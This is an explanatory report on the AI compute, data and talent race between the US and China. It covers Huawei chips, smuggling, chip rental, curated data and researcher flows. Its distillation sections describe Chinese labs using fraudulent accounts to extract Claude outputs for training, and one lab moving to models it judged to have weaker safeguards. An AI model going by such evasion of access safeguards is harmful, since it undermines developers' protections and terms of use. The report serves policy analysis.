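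Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips with better networking. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 accelerators that can all communicate at full speed, though that speed is less than half of Nvidia's. A larger system due in late 2026 links 8,192, but chips far apart share connections that can become congested. Its performance will depend on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well distant chips communicate.

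Huawei's software has been a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers may improve Huawei's software by using it more, as American developers did with Nvidia's.

### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power will be about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

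Memory is the main limit in 2026. CEIAS puts China's CXMT three to four years behind the best foreign memory makers, and CXMT is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks Huawei is getting the memory for its 2026 chips.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
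| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. About two-thirds of the chips with HBM use foreign supplies. Most of this foreign HBM comes from roughly 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought in late 2024, just before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year.

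If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers gave it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

More Chinese memory would not by itself close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in computing power, because Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese companies can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can get from Chinese memory. Epoch AI expects the memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028 but the advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would leave Nvidia with about 100 times as much computing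 power.

These projections depend on guesses about factories that Chinese companies are still building, and partly on the unit used. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, measured by memory bandwidth.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more compute than China could produce domestically until at least 2028. An American licensing decision could therefore change China's supply more than Huawei could in several years.

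### SMIC's yields

SMIC has to make Huawei's logic dies without EUV machines, and many of them probably do not work. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per unit of area and A the area of the die, the share of dies without a defect is roughly:

yield = e^(−D × A)

SMIC does not publish yields for these chips. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumed that 70% of the dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor work. The yields below use the defect density implied by that assumption.

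| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (phone) | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% |

Huawei's move to smaller dies for the Ascend 950 would therefore roughly double the working silicon it gets from each wafer. The formula somewhat underestimates how much of the silicon in large dies is usable, because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

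TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a newer phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and confirmed that SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, works for small chips. It predicted that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. That prediction now looks too strong, because Huawei was mass-producing the Ascend 950PR early in 2026 and Epoch AI believes its dies are made with N+3. TechInsights may still be right that the process is uneconomical, but a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may accept a high price.

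In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers through another company from TSMC rather than SMIC, despite the US controls. A teardown of its Ascend 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory.

Demand in China also exceeds Huawei's supply. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad for this reason, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

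### Horinger and Colossus 2

One of Huawei's largest data centres is at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing power from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat the units could remove, and from that inferred how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were available to fill the buildings.

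This gave an estimate for Horinger of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much when the estimate was published in early November. By 27 November, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger's estimated capacity was 5.5% of that, and even the top of the confidence interval would be less than a tenth.

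Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Much larger sites would have made the comparison unfair. Another building at Horinger should bring the total to 104,000 when it starts operating in December. A further one would bring it to 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

China has plenty of electricity, so power is unlikely to limit the Horinger data centre. The teardown found Taiwanese logic and Korean memory in the data centre's main chip. Huawei would have trouble building another such data centre from the same parts.

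### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has been an important source of compute for China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total.

The estimate draws on two separate calculations. The first adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

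The first calculation depends heavily on how much smuggling the authorities and the press detect. Epoch AI's central guess is that they detect about a quarter, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Even in the largest known case, the amount that reached China is uncertain. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but their explicit claim that chips reached China covers only $510 million worth.

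ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is fairly close but offers only weak confirmation. ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed much of that think tank's method for its second calculation.

Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap of about $3 billion would arise if smugglers hid the destination when the servers left Malaysia.

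More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips provide as much compute per gigawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but it covers most of an additional year.

Smuggled chips are probably less useful for training than their number suggests. Dealers described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, far too few for a frontier training run, and Nvidia does not repair smuggled equipment. But the Supermicro case involved much larger quantities, and a buyer with enough money could assemble a proper cluster from them.

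### Who controls a rented chip

Chinese companies may get more compute through rental than through smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Chips inside China bring the total to about 2.8 million, or 14% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need for training and use, was nearly the same.

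The rental figure is the least certain part. ChinaTalk counted known projects, such as a large ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the result to allow for unknown ones. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would disclose it.

The delay in sending data over long distances should not matter much to Chinese developers who use these chips for large training runs. The chips that have to exchange data constantly are all in the same data centre in Johor, and the developer in Beijing only has to send the training data and instructions, and collect the finished weights. A reader made this point in response to a ChinaTalk article, which had doubted that such training runs were possible because of the delay. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

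Control of such a cluster is divided. Suppose a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company that owns them. The developer decides what to run, but the company can cut off its access, and Malaysia can regulate or close the data centre. The United States can deny the company more chips and penalise it for breaking American export rules.

But none of them can take back a trained model, because the developer can download the weights and run them on chips in China. Ending a rental therefore only prevents future training runs.

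Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping which Chinese companies legally did so, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that took effect four days later (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to send such chips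 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The United States now claims authority over rentals of computing power even when the owner, the data centre and the customer are all foreign. To enforce this, it must know who the customers are. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. If officials cannot find the chips, they will have even more trouble identifying who uses them remotely.

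If the rule works, Chinese developers will have trouble replacing the compute they lose. At its estimated 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about 14 months of its entire output to match the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad.

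## Curated training data: what is scarce and what can be copied

A Chinese developer that loses access to chips it rents in Malaysia still has every dataset it has collected. Copying data leaves the original intact, so data is scarce only if its holder can keep others from getting it or if it is expensive to recreate.

### Who holds which data

Developers need different data at each stage of training. According to *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), pre-training requires trillions of tokens of raw text, fine-tuning requires millions of selected examples, and reinforcement learning requires millions of tasks with solutions, or interactive environments. Reinforcement learning is the form of post-training in which a model learns from its own graded attempts.

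| Kind of data | Who holds it | What a rival would need to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone; the non-profit Common Crawl gives away copies | Storage, software and people to clean it |
| Archives of books, news and forum posts | Publishers and websites | A licence, or lawful copies and a favourable court |
| Records of how people use a product | The company that runs the product | A product with as many users, or someone willing to sell the records |
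| Tasks, graded answers and practice environments | Developers and the vendors they hire | Experts' time, engineers and money |

Records of how people use a product are hard to buy. A company with a programming assistant can see which suggestions users accept and which they rewrite, while a newcomer has no users to observe. But some Chinese companies also hold large amounts of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* rates Xiaomi's data on how people use its devices, and ByteDance's video data, at least as highly as Apple's and Google's data.

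Expert-made data is expensive because it takes skilled work to produce. A practice environment for programming might contain a software project with a fault in it, an instruction to fix the fault, and hidden tests that check the result. The engineer who builds it has to make the task hard enough for the model to learn from and the tests strict enough that the model can't pass without fixing the fault. The finished environment, though, is a set of files that anyone with access could copy in minutes.

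### What curation does

Most raw web pages make poor training material. Developers first separate the text from menus and advertising, then filter out spam and badly written pages. They remove duplicates so that the model does not waste computation on repeated pages. Finally, they choose the mixture of topics and languages, usually after testing several mixtures on small models.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) measured how much filtering matters. They started with 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and had a Llama 3 model grade about 460,000 pages for educational value. They then trained a small program to imitate those grades and used it to grade the rest. Keeping only the higher-graded pages left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the total.

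They trained two identical small models on 350 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the filtered pages, so both used the same compute. The filtered data raised the score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the lead over guessing grew by half, from 8 points to 12. Filtering for educational pages favours exam questions, so the gain might be smaller for other uses.

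Removing more duplicates can make training data worse. When the same researchers removed duplicates across all of Common Crawl's snapshots, the oldest snapshots lost about 90% of their text, and the text that remained was worse than the text removed. They got better results by removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

Good data curation can replace a lot of compute. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 7 billion weights that roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 tests, although it was trained with 6.6 times less compute. The team published its data and methods, so rivals can build on them. The basic skill of cleaning web text is not scarce, although frontier developers keep their own data mixtures secret.

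### How much public text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of useful public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of that stock.

Huang Zhenxin, an executive at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, said in July that the world's usable training data had more or less run out, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. He was promoting a training method that, by his account, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as others get out of 40 trillion. His remark can fit the forecast if developers want only the best part of the 300 trillion tokens, as the FineWeb filter suggests they should.

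One way developers also reduce their need for new text is by training on synthetic data, which is text written by models. In Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), a model trained ten times on the same text correctly answered about 24% of the questions on a factual test, while one trained once on each of ten different rewritings answered about 29%. But Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained over several generations on earlier models' unfiltered output gradually lost the rarer parts of the original human data. Developers therefore discard bad outputs and keep human text in the training data.

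Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for text because the model generates its own attempts, but it requires good tasks and reliable grading. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that prompts, especially those that come with carefully designed environments, are often the hardest part of post-training data to obtain. The shortage has moved from text towards tasks, which developers can buy.

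### The market for expert-made data

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest companies hiring people to write and grade training examples, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other customers were Meta's competitors, and a data vendor can learn a lot about its customers' research from the tasks they order. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, was planning to leave. Google had intended to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, and in July Scale cut 14% of its staff.

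Customers could leave this quickly because they had other vendors, including Surge AI, Mercor and Turing, whereas a chipmaker that lost ASML would have no alternative supplier. The programmers, doctors and lawyers who do the work are mostly contractors, so they can also switch vendors. Meta gained a team and a large stake in a supplier, but it could not withhold expert-made data from anyone.

Interconnected describes the data industry as low-margin and easy to enter, and predicts that Chinese companies will meet Chinese demand in the same way. That seems right for ordinary labelling, but difficult practice environments take more skill, and their cost is rising. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That sum is a serious barrier for a start-up, but it is much less than the tens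 of billions of dollars that the leading developers spend on compute.

### Licences, courts and state programmes

An exclusive licence could in principle let one AI developer keep its rivals from using an archive, but the best-known deals have not been exclusive. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in early 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and made a similar deal with OpenAI a few months later. An owner would want a very high price for exclusivity, because it would give up the income from licensing the same archive to other buyers.

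Copyright can make books costly to use, depending on how the developer got them. In June 2025 a US judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not rely on fair use to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, acquiring those works lawfully would have cost about $10 million. On Alsup's reasoning, a rival that buys and scans books does not need the publishers' permission to train on them.

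Other judges have been less willing to accept fair use as a defence. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a court rejected it from a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. In a case that Meta won, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that authors could win later cases by proving that AI-written books reduce their sales. These are trial-court decisions, which other judges need not follow.

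ARI counted at least 47 US copyright suits over AI training around mid-2025, compared with about five in China, where the Communist Party can override the courts. It also argues that China gains from its population's data, from more than 700 million surveillance cameras, and from Chinese websites that block foreign visitors, while Chinese companies can read American sites fairly freely. The Chinese government is also paying for curation. Its National Data Administration has designated seven cities as data labelling bases and wants the industry to grow by more than 20% a year until 2027.

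ARI's case is stronger on legal risk than on the data itself. Camera footage does little to teach a language model to write software, and ARI names no leading model that owes its performance to state data. American platforms such as YouTube and Facebook also collect data from far more countries than Chinese platforms do. The lawsuits have not kept American developers from leading the field.

### How distillation copies curated knowledge

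A rival can copy some of the value of a model's training data from the model's answers. Suppose a US developer pays chemists to write thousands of worked solutions and trains a model on them. Without seeing those solutions, a rival can ask the model its own chemistry questions and train another model on the answers. The rival's model learns much of the reasoning the chemists taught, along with the original model's mistakes.

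In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token w a probability p(w), and the student gives it q(w). Training adjusts the student to minimise:

−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

The student thus learns the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative. Companies that sell access to a model generally do not reveal these probabilities, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. An outsider sees only the token the teacher wrote, w\*, and has to train the student to minimise −log q(w\*). Each example carries less information, so the student needs more of them.

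Answers are more useful for training when they include the reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on material from three commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone, but between 52% and 55% after training on the larger models' reasoning. On a harder test, MATH, the score rose only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

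Much of the GSM8K gain probably came simply from getting the small model to write out its working. Meta's instruction-trained version of the same model scores about 78% on GSM8K, though under different test conditions. The experiment is good evidence that a student model learns more from reasoning than from answers, but weaker evidence that a frontier teacher can give it abilities that ordinary post-training could not.

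### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The same month, Google complained of a campaign against its Gemini model that used more than 100,000 prompts, according to Computer Weekly. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign actors of extracting capabilities from American models, Axios reported (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

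In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to the three Anthropic had named, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

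Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the most detailed figures. The last column shows each total divided by the length of its period, since the periods vary.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
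| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, not as training examples. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

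A developer can also get the data without querying Claude. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations from data vendors. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to Claude for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Its customers include professors, students and hobbyists, and some sellers cover part of their costs by selling their customers' logs to model developers.

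Anthropic's attribution relies on its own account and network records, and the company has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. But a Reuters review in November also found Chinese developers training smaller models on the output of American models, though it left open how common the practice is, according to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026).

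DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. China's commerce ministry later called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Moonshot gave a fuller answer in July, after its Kimi K3 release led to new accusations. Huang said K3's improvement came from a new architecture and K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. That statement could be true even if Moonshot trained on some of Claude's answers.

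The White House's claim that a Chinese company had distilled Anthropic's newer Fable model has weaker support. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reported the accusation, but *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence for it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train K3. Anthropic's September figures for Moonshot mostly concern Opus, an older family of models. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release, conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

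Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But the Chinese companies offer those models openly, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses those companies of doing.

### How much capability distillation transfers

The best public evidence is DeepSeek's 2025 distillation of its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). MATH contains competition math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

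| Model | Active weights | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but scored little above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. Distillation seems to transfer problem-solving methods much better than broad knowledge, which a small model may lack the capacity to store. The MATH scores also slightly overstate the effect of distillation, because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics.

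Epoch AI concluded that distillation could cut the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, though it called the evidence patchy. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. Leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones such as MiniMax and Zhipu. If distillation cut a follower's needs to a third, a gap of more than threefold would remain. The follower would also still need chips to serve customers.

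Lambert is more sceptical. In February he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but he did not consider it crucial. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but that judgement is out of date because DeepSeek had 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total would be between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

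Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that frontier models' output is a useful starting point but not the main source of Chinese progress. His main reason does not depend on how much output is copied. A student model can use a teacher model's answers to get started in a new field, such as research-level physics, but large-scale reinforcement learning has to use the student's own attempts. Generating them takes most of the compute in that stage, which now accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance.

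Anthropic disagrees. It says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected produced significant gains in programming and reasoning, but it has not said how large the gains were. Its report also describes a use that Lambert underrates: Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and judge other models' answers. A rival can therefore also get help with the expert-made material for reinforcement learning, although it still has to do the training itself.

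Curated data thus resembles what Marty and Warin call a "quasi-essential" facility, which a competitor can do without, but only by offering a less attractive product. According to Interconnected, a complete end to distillation would probably set some Chinese developers back temporarily, especially independent ones. In the terms used for compute and research skill, other inputs can substitute for curated data fairly easily.

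### Can developers stop it?

Anthropic's early results in October suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Even a 99% cut may not be enough, because one per cent of Alibaba's estimated total would still be 15 to 38 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. The quality of the data that gets through may matter more. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and *The Distillation Game* found that summaries teach a student model less than full reasoning but still help.

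Safeguards can also lead distillers to target other models. Anthropic reported that Zhipu stopped trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because it considered their safeguards weaker. One developer's precautions therefore achieve little unless its competitors take similar ones.

Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Keeping a model private is the surest protection, but the developer gives up most of the revenue. The United States briefly put export controls on Fable and Mythos and lifted them on 30 June. Uren thinks those controls probably prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept almost everyone else from using the models too.

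## The researchers who design and train frontier models

A company that has copied millions of Claude's answers still needs people who can turn them into a good model. Many people can do parts of that work, but few have made the main decisions in a frontier-scale training run, such as the shape of the network, the mixture of data and the settings that control how fast the weights change, and seen the results.

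### A few hundred people

The wider AI workforce is large. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), counted 220,520 people in the United States whose published research, datasets or models identified them as top AI authors and inventors. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) counted only people whose jobs involve developing, applying or researching deep learning and similar techniques, and still found more than 17,000 in Germany, which has hardly any frontier developers.

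The scarce group is far smaller than the workforce as a whole. A headhunter estimated that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI pay. A ByteDance recruiter told the same outlet that the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. The head of recruiting at Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, assumes that only 50 people in the world can do a given job well, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). These numbers are rough, since recruiters benefit when candidates seem rare, but even ten times as many people would be a tiny part of the workforce.

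### What they know that papers leave out

Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe", and much of it is tacit.

One part is knowing which small experiments predict large runs. A frontier run costs too much to repeat, so researchers test ideas on small models and extrapolate. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a curve of this form:

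L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here L is the model's error on text it was not trained on, C is the compute, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The values of a and b come from the small runs.

A design that does better at small scale can do worse at large scale. Suppose design A has a removable error of 1.00 × C^(−0.05) and design B has one of 1.10 × C^(−0.07), where C is compute, measured in multiples of the amount used in one small test.

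| Compute | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.577 |

A researcher who compared the designs at 100 times the scale of the smallest test would choose A, and the full run would end with 9% more removable error than with B. Several small runs could in principle show that B improves faster, but random variation between runs can hide such a small difference. Experienced researchers have a better idea of which improvements tend to still help at larger scale.

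Researchers also have to rescue training runs that are failing. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, reported that the error jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a saved copy from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when tried on a different saved copy, so bad data alone was not the cause. This remedy is public, but an engineer watching a live run still has to judge whether a jump will pass, needs a restart or reveals a flaw in the design. 宁 (2026) estimates in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary on the economics of AI pay, that a crash on tens of thousands of chips can waste more than 100 million yuan ($14 million) in a few days.

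Researchers also know which ideas have failed. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model described two approaches that had not worked, but companies rarely publish such results. A newcomer may therefore spend months and a lot of compute repeating a rival's failed experiments.

### Why researchers gather where the compute is

People can learn most of this only by working on large training runs. Universities teach the mathematics and let students train small models, but Stanford HAI lists one notable model from academia in 2025, compared with 87 from industry.

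Even companies offer few chances to learn pre-training. Pre-training teams have to fit their improvements into a few big runs a year, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, while post-training teams can improve a model more or less continuously. This makes post-training easier for smaller developers to enter. In China, only about a dozen companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training, a recruiter estimated in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). If each made two or three big runs a year, there would be 24 to 36 chances a year to lead one in the whole country, which would be consistent with a pool of about 200 experienced leaders.

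A good researcher is also worth more to a company with more compute. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, so a researcher who made that compute 1% more productive would have been worth about $90 million a year. The same improvement would be worth $1 million to a company that spent $100 million. The largest buyers of chips can therefore outbid everyone else for researchers, and researchers want to work where they can run more experiments.

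*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that in 2022 AI staff in every sector of the US economy were more likely than other staff to move to technology companies. The study covers the wider AI workforce, so it is only indirect evidence about the people who lead frontier training runs.

Researchers do not have to live near the chips, since a developer in Beijing can train a model on a cluster in Malaysia. Talent and compute are concentrated in the same companies more than in the same places.

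### Where they trained and where they work

No public census covers the researchers who design and train frontier models. The best available counts use authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. The figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which draws on two studies by the Paulson Institute, a US think tank.

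| Share of top-tier NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

By 2025, China had become the largest contributor to the conference, according to Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025). KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reported that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among authors, ahead of Google. But frontier developers publish little about their best work, and most conference papers involve small models. These counts are therefore a better measure of the pool from which future leaders will come than of who can lead a frontier run today.

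American institutions depend heavily on Chinese researchers. KrASIA cites a Paulson Institute estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations come from China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that Americans and Chinese together made up 75% of this group in 2022, so the American share was about 37%.

Most Chinese researchers who had established themselves in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who were there in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025. Ten had left for China and three for other countries. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year, during a period of visa delays, espionage accusations and pandemic travel bans.

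The ten who went to China included Yang Zhilin, who studied at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. One departure from such a small group can create a competitor, so a high retention rate is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary engineers.

The United States is gaining fewer AI researchers from abroad. Stanford HAI's 12-month rolling average of net arrivals of AI authors and inventors fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Pal and colleagues found that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, and that the share of Chinese-trained staff is falling in several countries. Both datasets leave out workers in China. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more of China's best researchers now stay there.

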